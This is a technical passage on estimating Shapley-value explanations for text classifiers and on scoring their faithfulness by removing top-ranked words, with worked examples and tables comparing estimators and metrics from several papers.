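Computing exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output on every coalition. A text of *n* words has 2<sup>*n*</sup> coalitions, so 14 words need 16,384 model calls and 30 words need 1,073,741,824. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, timed several "decision models", which are language models that return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass. One with 0.8 billion parameters took about 45 milliseconds per call. At that speed, with calls made one at a time, a 14-word text takes 12 minutes and a 30-word text takes a year and a half. Designs that average over several replacements for the absent words take longer because they need several calls per coalition.

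In practice, people run the classifier on a small share of the coalitions and estimate the values from those. The estimates then contain sampling noise, which affects any comparison between designs.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Draw a random order of the words.
2. Start from the empty text and add the words in that order, each in its usual place, running the classifier after every addition.
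3. Credit each word with the change in output when it enters.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each word's credits.

Once the outputs for the empty and full texts are known, each order takes *n* − 1 calls. The credits within an order add up to the total effect, so the averages do too, however few orders there are. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the review "slow confusing film", "slow" adds 0.20 in half of the orders and 0.05 in the other half, so an estimate from a single order differs from the word's Shapley value of 0.125 by 0.075. The typical error is 0.015 with 25 orders and 0.0075 with 100.

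Running each order backwards as well often helps. The order "slow, confusing, film" credits "slow" with 0.20 and the reverse order credits it with 0.05, which average to its exact value of 0.125. The average is exact whenever words interact only in pairs, because each word of a pair enters first in one of the two orders. It can be wrong for larger interactions. If three tokens raise the output from 0 to 1 only when all are present, averaging an order and its reverse gives half the credit to the first token and half to the last, although each token's Shapley value is one third.

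The coalitions in a reversed order are the complements of those in the original, meaning that they keep exactly the words that the others leave out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why sampling such pairs works well. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the outputs for coalitions and their complements. Leaving out "film", which has no effect, the value of "slow" is

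$$\phi_{\text{slow}}=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{slow})-v(\text{confusing})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{both})-v(\text{neither})\bigr]=\tfrac12(-0.20)+\tfrac12(0.45)=0.125.$$

Anything that adds the same amount to a coalition and its complement cancels out of the Shapley values, and paired sampling removes it from the start by evaluating the two together. Pairing means that a fixed number of calls covers fewer independent coalitions, but it gave lower errors than unpaired sampling in all of the experiments that Fumagalli and colleagues ran to compare them.

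### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one score per word such that the scores of the kept words add up to a good prediction of the output:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S\neq\emptyset,N}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

subject to the constraint that the scores sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). The kernel π gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. In a 14-word text, a coalition of one word or of 13 words weighs 924 times as much as a coalition of seven. The formula would give the empty and full texts infinite weight, so the constraint takes their place.

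The regression can be solved by hand when "slow" and "confusing" are the only players. "Slow" alone raises the output by 0.20 and "confusing" alone by 0.40, but their scores must sum to 0.45. Because the two words have equal weights, the best fit subtracts half of the 0.15 excess from each, giving 0.125 and 0.325, which are the Shapley values. Abraham Charnes and three co-authors proved in 1988 that this regression always recovers the Shapley values when it includes every coalition. KernelSHAP includes only a sample of coalitions, usually drawn with probability proportional to their weights, so it returns an approximation.

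A good linear fit matters for the approximation, though the exact result does not require one. If adding up word scores predicts the outputs poorly, the solution depends heavily on which coalitions were sampled. In one of Delaunay's tests, on yes/no questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the regression explained a median of only 3% of the variance in the probabilities. It explained 33% of the variance in the log-odds, although Delaunay cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable.

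### Cost and stability on real texts

Yang and colleagues measured how much the estimates depend on the random seed, the number that determines which samples the program draws. They explained a fine-tuned BERT's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews, running each method with five seeds on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. The table gives the average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

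| Estimate | Rank correlation | Shared tokens in top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 |

With 200 coalitions, a common choice at the time, two runs shared about one of their top five tokens. Permutation sampling looks far better at 25 samples, but each sample is a full ordering of the tokens, so 25 samples for a 200-token review take about 5,000 model calls. Yang and colleagues' paper attributes the 183 seconds to KernelSHAP in its introduction, but its results show that the figure is for permutation sampling.

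They also found that rankings can differ between runs even when the values are very similar. With 25 coalitions, KernelSHAP's values had a mean squared difference between runs that rounded to zero, but the rankings were almost unrelated. Most tokens in a long review have values close to zero, so tiny errors can reorder them. Stability also fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that particular words and phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that a sample is less likely to include all the important ones as the text grows.

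In November 2026, Delaunay reported that KernelSHAP with 512 coalitions took 13 to 54 seconds per text on five fast decision models, and 290 seconds on a slower one, Nimble-9B. These models were no faster per call than BERT was for Yang and colleagues, but some of them are much larger, with up to nine billion parameters, and Delaunay ran them on a desktop graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Delaunay also compared smaller samples with a reference estimate from 1,024 coalitions. For the log-odds version and multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 128 coalitions, 0.79 with 256 and 0.86 with 512. On the probability scale, it was 0.84 with 512. These figures come from ten texts and one model, and the reference is itself an estimate. The top 20% of words overlapped with the reference by 77% in the log-odds version and 84% on the probability scale. An evaluation that removes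 only the top words depends more on this overlap than on the correlation across the whole text.

### Amortised explainers

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict Shapley values from the text. Yang and colleagues built one by adding a layer to BERT that outputs a score for each token. They trained it to match values from permutation sampling with 25 orders. The trained model estimates the values for a new text in a single pass that takes under 50 milliseconds, without calling the classifier.

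On Yelp, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the permutation-sampling values, compared with 0.24 for KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions and 0.51 with 2,000. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it reached 0.42, while KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions reached 0.60. Permutation sampling did about as well as this method with only three orders on Yelp and two on MNLI.

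Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 explained reviews were enough to train the explainer to perform well, but computing those explanations at 184 seconds each takes almost 11 days on one processor. Explaining a review with three orders instead would take about 22 seconds, so on Yelp the explainer starts to save time only after some 40,000 reviews. Each new classifier also needs its own training set.

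A trained explainer returns the same output every time for a given text, but that output still depends on randomness in the training. When Yang and colleagues retrained the explainer on the same Yelp data with different seeds, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.76. Rerunning a single trained explainer cannot reveal these differences, or any errors that all the explainers share.

The prediction can also serve as a starting point for sampling. Combining it with two random orders gave a correlation of 0.64 on Yelp, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. The published algorithm adds the prediction to the credits from *m* orders and divides by *m*, so the scores' total is too high. Dividing by *m* + 1 would fix this by treating the prediction as one more order.

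### Estimators from 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues' own estimator, OddSHAP, extends the regression to include joint effects of several words. It samples coalitions in pairs and uses decision trees to find the groups of words that matter most. It keeps only groups with an odd number of words, because even-sized groups cancel out. It then fits a function of the single words and the remaining groups, and returns that function's exact Shapley values.

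The test used 30 film-review excerpts from IMDB, each 14 tokens long, short enough to compute exact Shapley values for a DistilBERT classifier (a smaller version of BERT). Each method could make 1,440 model calls, about 9% of the number needed for exact values.

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Typical error per token |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.000620 | 0.025 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.009 |
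| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.007 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.006 |

LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the outputs and then corrects for what the trees miss. OddSHAP ranked best on average over eight tasks, most of them not about text, but RegressionMSR was more accurate here. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more words had an error of 0.0016, 50 times that of RegressionMSR, although it was very accurate for several models built from decision trees. This suggests that interactions among that many words matter in text classifiers.

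These methods all choose their coalitions without using the classifier's outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses them adaptively. It maintains a statistical model of the outputs, with uncertainty estimates, and repeatedly picks the pair of coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 of the paper's 15 tasks combined, it had the lowest error at every number of calls tested. Its lead was less clear on the 14-token IMDB excerpts, where its average rank among seven estimators was 2.9 with 256 calls, 2.0 with 2,048 and 1.7 with 8,192, which is half the number of calls needed to compute the exact values.

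Choosing coalitions adaptively also takes time. Rundel and colleagues found that adaptive selection was worthwhile when a model call took 0.1 seconds or more, but OddSHAP was faster when a call took 0.01 seconds. Yang and colleagues' BERT took about 0.017 seconds per coalition. If each coalition needs only one call, adaptive selection may not be worthwhile for a classifier of that size. With ten replacements per coalition, each value would take about 0.17 seconds, so adaptive selection may be worthwhile.

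### When the classifier's answers vary

To deal with randomly varying answers, Naudot and colleagues propose storing each coalition's first answer and reusing it. This also saves calls. With ten features, a program that makes a new call for every value in the formula makes 10,240 calls, while one that reuses answers makes 1,024.

Reusing one answer per coalition makes the values sum correctly, but they can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model answers "negative" or "positive" at random, with the probabilities from the two-word version of the review, and a coalition's value is 1 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". In 30% of runs, the model answers "positive" for the empty text and "negative" for the other three coalitions, which gives "slow" and "confusing" 0.5 each. In another 30%, it answers "negative" every time, which gives them both 0. Both results satisfy efficiency, but the Shapley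 values for the underlying probabilities are 0.125 for "slow" and 0.325 for "confusing".

Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise, but Naudot and colleagues point out that it does not restore efficiency if the program draws new answers each time the coalition comes up. Averaging, say, 100 answers per coalition and reusing the stored average combines the two remedies. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored answers can make a model seem less variable than it is, so a stability check has to start with an empty store.

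Label probabilities depend on how the request is written and which software version runs the model. Delaunay got identical probabilities from identical requests to models on a local machine. But asking Nimble-9B two questions in one request changed 15% of its answers to the multiple-choice question, and a software update changed how another model responded to such combined requests. Stored outputs therefore need a record of the full request and the software version.

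Random replacement causes similar variation even when the classifier is deterministic, because the output depends on the donor text. In permutation sampling, using one donor for a whole order keeps the credits adding up within that order, but the estimates still vary with the choice of donors. Random replacement may therefore need more calls than padding to reach the same precision.

### Separating noise from differences between designs

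Faithfulness scores usually depend on which words an explanation ranks highest. Suppose two tokens have exact values of 0.06 and 0.04, and only one place is left in the top-*k* set. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, permutation sampling with a typical error of 0.025 puts them in the wrong order 29% of the time. With RegressionMSR's typical error of 0.006, this happens less than 1% of the time.

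Testing more texts does not solve this, because noise makes a ranking more like a random one and so lowers the average score of any design whose exact ranking would beat a random ranking. For example, Yang and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. KernelSHAP did worse with 200 coalitions than with 2,000 or 8,000, even though all three versions estimate the same values. One design can therefore appear less faithful than another only because it is noisier. If both are very noisy, a real difference between them can disappear.

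A check for this takes four steps:

1. Estimate each design's values on the same texts with at least five random seeds.
2. Compute the rank correlation and the overlap of the top-*k* sets between seeds, separately for short and long texts.
3. Compute the faithfulness score for each seed, and compare its spread with the gap between the designs.
4. Double the number of coalitions or orders and repeat, until the gap stops changing noticeably.

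The spread between seeds shows how much the score varies by chance, but not how much noise lowers the score across all seeds. Doubling the number of model calls helps to reveal this. If one design's score then rises much more than the other's, part of the original gap came from noise.

The correlation between runs with different seeds also gives a rough idea of how many calls are enough. If two independent runs have a correlation of *r* and their errors are purely random, each run has a correlation of about √*r* with the exact values, and doubling the number of calls raises *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). For permutation sampling with 25 orders on Yelp, *r* = 0.84 implies a correlation of 0.92 with the exact values. By the same reasoning, rankings from two and five orders should have correlations of 0.50 and 0.66 with those from 25 orders, close to the 0.52 and 0.69 that Yang and colleagues measured.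 The formula is too optimistic for their KernelSHAP runs. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 coalitions should have raised *r* from 0.37 to 0.70, but they measured 0.63.

A text of up to ten words has at most 1,024 coalitions, so one can compute the exact Shapley values and measure the estimation error directly. Good results on such short texts do not carry over to full-length reviews, where the same number of model calls gives much less stable rankings.

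## Scoring faithfulness by removing words

Researchers score the faithfulness of an explanation by removing the words it ranks highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) traces the usual scores to the single principle that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. The scores differ in whether the evaluator removes the top words or keeps only them, and in the scale used to measure the change.

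### The three main scores

Let *p* be the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. For *N* texts, the log-odds score (LOR), comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{LOR}(k)&=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{p(x_i^{-k})}{p(x_i)},\\ \text{Comprehensiveness}(k)&=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(x_i)-p(x_i^{-k})\bigr],\\ \text{Sufficiency}(k)&=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[p(x_i)-p(x_i^{+k})\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

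Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the full text, and its top-*k* set is the words in the first *k* places, or the first *k* per cent, of the ranking. The text without that set is *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−*k*</sup>, and the text with only that set is *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+*k*</sup>.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of faithfulness. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. The two measures originally applied to passages that a model picked out, and DeYoung and colleagues extended them to word scores by treating the top-ranked words as the passage. They offered the measures as a starting point and considered the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

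In "slow confusing film", the Shapley values rank "confusing" first, "slow" second and "film" last. With one word in the top-*k* set, the scores are:

| Score | Text the classifier receives | Calculation | Value | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOR | "slow film" | ln(0.70/0.95) | −0.305 | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | "slow film" | 0.95 − 0.70 | 0.25 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | "confusing" | 0.95 − 0.90 | 0.05 | Lower |
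| Change in log-odds | "slow film" | 0.85 − 2.94 | −2.10 | Lower |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means removing the top words made the class more likely, which counts against the explanation. Negative sufficiency means the top words alone make the class more likely than the full text does. Lu measured a sufficiency of −0.009 on SST-2 for random replacement with reweighting, so on average the top fifth of the words gave the class a slightly higher probability than the whole review did.

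### Deletion and insertion curves

Instead of choosing one *k*, an evaluator can remove the words one at a time in ranked order and plot the probability after each step. This gives a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from the empty text and adds the words in the same order. Delaunay credits the use of the areas under these curves as scores to work by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018. For the ranking "confusing", "slow", "film", the curves are:

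| Number of words removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6625 |
| Insertion | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.825 |

A faithful ranking should make the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. Zhou and Shah define comprehensiveness and sufficiency as averages over these steps, including both ends. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.6625 = 0.2875, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.825 = 0.125. The area under a deletion curve therefore gives the same information as this version of comprehensiveness, apart from small differences in how programs compute areas. For example, joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.642 and 0.858 instead of the means 0.6625 and 0.825.

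The two end points of each curve are the classifier's outputs for the full and empty texts, so they are the same for every ranking of the text's words. Only the points between them can differ, which means two of the four points for a three-word review and 19 of the 21 for a 20-word review.

### The name "log-odds"

The log-odds score goes back to Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who introduced the explanation method DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. To turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, they erased up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, starting with those that most favoured the original digit over the target. They then measured the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two digits' probabilities. A larger increase for the target digit meant a better explanation.

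Jianbo Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, applied the idea to Shapley explanations of text. They replaced the top words in 1,000 test texts with padding and plotted the score of the predicted class against the percentage of words masked. A lower score was better here, because the text had no target class whose probability should rise. The formula in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020), which introduced HEDGE, contains only the probabilities of the predicted class before and after masking, and Lu uses the same formula. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes it as a difference in negative log probabilities, which is equivalent. If masking lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the result is −ln 0.95 minus −ln 0.70, or −0.305.

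LOR is therefore a log ratio of probabilities, and the true change in log-odds has a second term. If the probability goes from *p* to *p*′, the change is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{p'}{p}+\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p'}.$$

In the film review, the first term is −0.305 and the second is ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.792, so the total is −2.10. The second term is large when the classifier starts out nearly certain, which is common in fine-tuned models. In this state, which researchers call saturation, the probability is so close to 0 or 1 that removing one word hardly changes it.

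Delaunay gives the example of a text with two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Comprehensiveness is 0.046 and LOR is −0.048, so switching between the two metrics doesn't reveal the lost evidence. When the probabilities before and after removal are both close to 1, LOR is almost exactly the negative of comprehensiveness. It behaves like true log-odds only when the probability after removal is close to zero.

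The scale used to measure comprehensiveness can also favour one version of an explanation method. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP on the probability scale with a log-odds version on six decision models. On all six, each version had the higher comprehensiveness when it was measured on that version's own scale. These differences were in the expected direction, but they were small and not statistically significant.

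### Two readings of the same altered text

LOR and comprehensiveness both compare the full text with the text that lacks its top words. If the evaluator uses the same *k* and removal rule for both, they need exactly the same model calls. For a single text, either score determines the other once the original probability is known:

$$\text{LOR}=\ln\left(1-\frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{p}\right).$$

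In the film review, ln(1 − 0.25/0.95) is again −0.305. On any one text, the two scores must therefore agree on which of two rankings is better. They can disagree only when averaged over several texts, because the logarithm gives large falls more weight.

Lu scored random and conditional replacement, each with and without reweighting, on SST-2, SNIPS (short requests to a voice assistant) and 20 Newsgroups (longer forum posts). When Lu replaced the top 20% of words with padding, LOR and comprehensiveness ranked the four designs in the same order on all three datasets, so the order does not depend on taking the logarithm. The two scores are not independent tests of the designs, however, because any peculiarity in how BERT reacts to the padded texts affects both.

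Some papers use different altered texts for the two scores. The HEDGE paper deletes the top words for comprehensiveness but replaces them with padding tokens for LOR. For BERT on SST-2 with the top 20% of words, leave-one-out did better than L-Shapley on comprehensiveness (0.464 against 0.435) but worse on LOR (−0.723 against −0.809). The reversal may come from the removal rule or from the logarithm, and the published averages aren't enough to determine which.

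Sufficiency adds more information because its texts contain only the top words. Keeping the top *k* words is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency of a ranking equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking with *n* − *k* words removed. A ranking can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if either of two words alone guarantees the prediction, keeping only the first preserves the prediction, but so does removing only the first.

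### How a few texts can dominate the average

Comprehensiveness for one text cannot exceed 1, but LOR has no lower limit. When a probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, comprehensiveness rises by 0.009 while LOR falls by 2.30. A few texts whose probability falls close to zero can therefore outweigh all the others in the average LOR.

Suppose two designs explain the same ten texts, and each text has an original probability of 0.98. Removing design A's top words halves the probability of every text, to 0.49. Removing design B's top words lowers the probability of nine texts only to 0.88, but lowers that of the tenth almost to zero.

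| Probabilities after removal | LOR | Comprehensiveness | Mean change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten texts at 0.49 | −0.69 | 0.49 | −3.93 |
| B: nine at 0.88, one at 0.001 | −0.79 | 0.19 | −2.79 |
| B: nine at 0.88, one at 0.01 | −0.56 | 0.19 | −2.56 |

B has the better LOR if the tenth text's probability ends at 0.001, and the worse LOR if it ends at 0.01. In both cases the classifier clearly no longer predicts the original class for that text, and its behaviour on the other nine is the same. Whether A or B has the better LOR thus depends on how close to zero that one probability gets.

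Lu's results suggest that real averages also combine very large drops on some reviews with small drops on others. For ordinary random replacement on SST-2, mean comprehensiveness was 0.388 and mean LOR was −2.63. If every review's probability had fallen by 0.388 from near 1, mean LOR would have been only about −0.5. Both averages would fit if the probability fell to about 0.001 for roughly 39% of reviews and did not change for the rest. Other patterns are possible, but the probability must have fallen very close to zero for a substantial minority of reviews.

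Setting a minimum probability limits this effect. Delaunay keeps probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999 when computing log-odds, and with the same minimum, no text could contribute less than about −9.2 to LOR. The evaluator should choose the limit before seeing the results, because it can change which design ranks first. Readers could also tell whether a difference in LOR comes from many texts or a few if the evaluator published the median and the share of texts whose predicted class changed.

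### The evaluator's choices

A faithfulness score depends on several decisions that readers can't infer from its name. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) describe many of theirs in detail in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, which tests whether removing attention layers from language models makes explanations less faithful. They used five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and eight datasets, including SST-2. They drew 200 random texts from each dataset, published which texts they used, and explained them with KernelSHAP and LIME. They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

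**How many words to remove.** A small *k* tests only the top-ranked words. Increasing *k* tests more of the ranking, but the remaining texts look less like real ones. Lu used 10% to 50% to limit this problem. DeYoung and colleagues suggest either setting *k* to the average length of the passages that people marked in the same dataset or averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Averaging avoids relying on one arbitrary number, but it can hide that one design is better at finding the most important word and another at finding the next five.

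**How to round and average.** Ten per cent of a nine-word text is 0.9 words, so rounding down removes nothing and rounding up removes one word. This matters for datasets like SNIPS, where Lu's texts average nine words. Delaunay rounds up and, when several percentages give the same number of words, counts that number only once. For a nine-word text, DeYoung and colleagues' five percentages then become three tests, which remove one, two and five words.

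The divisor also varies. DeYoung and colleagues divide by the number of percentages plus one, because their sum formally includes a step that removes nothing, and Tropeano and colleagues use the same formula. With five percentages, comprehensiveness can then be at most 5/6, even if the probability falls from 1 to 0 every time. The table applies several published rules to the same ranking of "slow confusing film", assuming that percentages round up to whole words.

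| Averaging rule | Words removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Top word only | 1 | 0.250 |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.242 |
| Tropeano and colleagues | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.275 |
| Zhou and Shah | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.288 |
| Delaunay | 1, 2 | 0.350 |

Papers use the name "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC, for different rules. DeYoung and colleagues use it for their average over five percentages, while the HEDGE paper uses it for comprehensiveness at a single percentage. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) uses it for the sum of the falls after removing the top one to ten words, divided by 11.

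**What replaces the removed words.** The evaluator also needs a removal rule, which can differ from the one in the Shapley design. Zhou and Shah delete words. Lu replaces them with padding and repeats the test with deletion. In Delaunay's tests, replacing words with a mask token gave lower comprehensiveness than deleting them. Jianbo Chen and colleagues used zero padding both to compute the explanations and to score them. When a design uses the same rule as the evaluator, its explanations are based on the classifier's responses to the kind of text that appears in the test, which may give it an advantage over other designs.

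**Signed or absolute values.** In "plot is fun but confusing", the word "fun" counts strongly against the negative label. A signed ranking puts it last, while a ranking by absolute value puts it near the top. If the evaluator removes the top two words, the signed ranking, which Lu treats as correct, leads to the removal of "confusing" and "plot". An absolute ranking may instead lead to the removal of "confusing" and "fun", whose effects partly cancel. Comprehensiveness is higher when the removed words support the predicted class, so signed rankings suit it better. Some methods give no sign. The simple gradient method in Zhou and Shah's comparison, for instance, is at a disadvantage because it scores a word only by the size of the gradient.

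The formulas use the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text, even if it predicts another class after the removal. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.10 in a two-class task, comprehensiveness is 0.85. A program that mistakenly uses the highest probability each time would compare 0.95 with 0.90, the new probability of the other class, and report a fall of only 0.05.

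Tropeano and colleagues scored the tokens of the task prompt as well as those of the text, so the top 10% may include parts of the instructions. Removing instruction tokens changes the question the model is asked as well as the evidence it is given. If the Shapley design keeps the prompt fixed, the evaluator should also keep it fixed and calculate the percentages from the review alone.

### Random rankings as a reference

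A comprehensiveness of 0.25 has no fixed meaning, because the possible range depends on the classifier and the texts. If removing the top words leaves a classifier evenly split between its classes, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.50 with two classes and to 0.05 with 20. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 with two classes and 0.90 with 20, and LOR is −0.64 and −2.94 respectively, although the explanation may be equally good in both cases.

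A random ranking shows how much the probability falls when the evaluator removes words without guidance. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings per dataset. The random rankings' sufficiency (lower is better) was 0.330 on their film reviews and 0.487 on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. LIME scored 0.093 and 0.389. Since random rankings also scored worse on e-SNLI, part of the difference between LIME's two scores comes from the data and the model. On e-SNLI, a ranking by attention weights (which determine how much the network draws on each token) scored 0.583, worse than random.

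Random rankings can also expose a faulty score. One score in Zhou and Shah's comparison measures how steadily the probability rises as words are added from least to most important. Random rankings got the best result, 0.599, ahead of all six explanation methods. This is probably because a good ranking leaves the decisive words until last, so the probability fluctuates for most of the sequence and then jumps.

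Random rankings can also be used to check the evaluator's program. When the evaluator averages over every number of words from zero to *n*, a random ranking should have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because the words removed and the words kept are both random subsets. In "slow confusing film", both average exactly 0.20 over the six possible rankings. Zhou and Shah's random rankings scored 0.218 and 0.212.

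### Leave-one-out and the best possible ranking

When the evaluator removes only one word, no ranking can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness or LOR, provided that leave-one-out uses the evaluator's removal rule, because it ranks first the word whose removal lowers the probability most. The HEDGE paper reports that leave-one-out beat HEDGE when the evaluator removed few words, and suggests that this is because leave-one-out ranks words by the same effect that the evaluator measures. A Shapley design that loses to leave-one-out at *k* = 1 is therefore not necessarily less faithful.

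With more words, leave-one-out can fail badly. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where removing any one adjective may not change the model's output. A Shapley design should have an advantage here because it also measures each word's effect when the others are absent. If it does not beat leave-one-out, which needs only *n* + 1 model calls, the extra calls have not improved the score.

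The upper end of the range comes from searching directly for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this with beam search for a RoBERTa model on film-review sentences that averaged 19 words, scoring rankings by comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The program tries every word in first place, then every remaining word in second place, and so on until the rankings are complete. After each step, it keeps at most 100 partial rankings, choosing those with the best scores so far.

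The table shows the results. The percentages give each method's position between the random ranking (0%) and the search (100%).

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Position | Sufficiency | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0% | 0.212 | 0% |
| Simple gradient | 0.327 | 21% | 0.108 | 54% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 56% | 0.040 | 90% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% | 0.034 | 93% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% | 0.033 | 93% |
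| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% | 0.020 | 100% |

SHAP's comprehensiveness of 0.612 is well above random but falls short of the maximum by a quarter of the available range. Leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME score almost the same on sufficiency. The search took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking at each step, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

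Beam search may miss the best ranking, so its score is a lower bound on the maximum. For short texts, an evaluator can find the exact maximum from the model's outputs for all 2<sup>*n*</sup> coalitions, without trying all *n*! rankings, because the score depends only on which words are present at each step. A 14-word text has 87 billion rankings but only 16,384 coalitions. Computing exact Shapley values with the evaluator's removal rule requires the same outputs, so finding the maximum then takes no extra model calls.

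Zhou and Shah recommend using the search result as the explanation. They argue that anyone who accepts the score as a measure of quality should prefer the ranking that maximises it. They also tested whether the search might exploit quirks of the score. Its rankings did well on a related measure, the share of words that must be removed in ranked order before the predicted class changes. The average was 25% for the search, compared with 28% for LIME and 36% for SHAP.

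A test with planted evidence gave more mixed results. Zhou and Shah assigned random labels to the reviews, then inserted or changed words to match, so that a model could predict the labels only from those words. When they added a short sentence to the reviews of one class only, the search placed 92% of the planted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 84% for LIME and 75% for SHAP. When they instead altered common words in both classes, for example using "a" for one label and "the" for the other, the search found 60% of the relevant words and SHAP found 65%, even though the search was built to maximise the removal scores. Removing "the" takes away evidence for one label without adding evidence for the other, because no "a" replaces it.

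## What published comparisons found

Most published studies compare whole explanation methods. These methods can differ in their coalitions, removal rule and number of model calls, so several things could explain a gap or a tie between two scores. Lu comes closest to changing one part of the Shapley design at a time. The earlier papers are still useful, partly because some of their surprising results have simple explanations.

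### Comparisons from 2020 and 2024

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, the 2020 paper by Hanjie Chen, Zheng and Ji that introduced HEDGE, has an early table with several Shapley methods. They explained three classifiers (BERT and two older kinds of network) on SST-2 and on 2,000 IMDB film reviews, which are much longer than SST-2's sentences. The table gives their results for BERT with the top 20% of words removed.

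| Ranking | SST-2: comprehensiveness | SST-2: LOR | IMDB: comprehensiveness | IMDB: LOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | −0.765 | 0.223 | −0.917 |
| C-Shapley | 0.410 | −0.754 | 0.331 | −0.973 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | −0.809 | 0.347 | −1.024 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.462 | −0.836 | 0.355 | −1.037 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | −0.723 | 0.335 | −0.849 |
| LIME | 0.134 | −0.186 | 0.060 | −0.133 |
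| HEDGE | 0.479 | −0.862 | 0.411 | −1.126 |

For every classifier and dataset, sampled Shapley values had the highest comprehensiveness of the four Shapley methods, and L-Shapley had the second highest. C-Shapley scored at most 0.025 below L-Shapley, even though the two methods use different coalitions.

KernelSHAP's low scores are probably weak evidence about its design. If it used the same removal rule as the sampled Shapley values, both methods estimate the same numbers, and the gap between their scores comes from estimation error. The gap was larger on the longer IMDB reviews (0.13) than on SST-2 (0.05), which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that KernelSHAP's rankings are less stable on longer texts.

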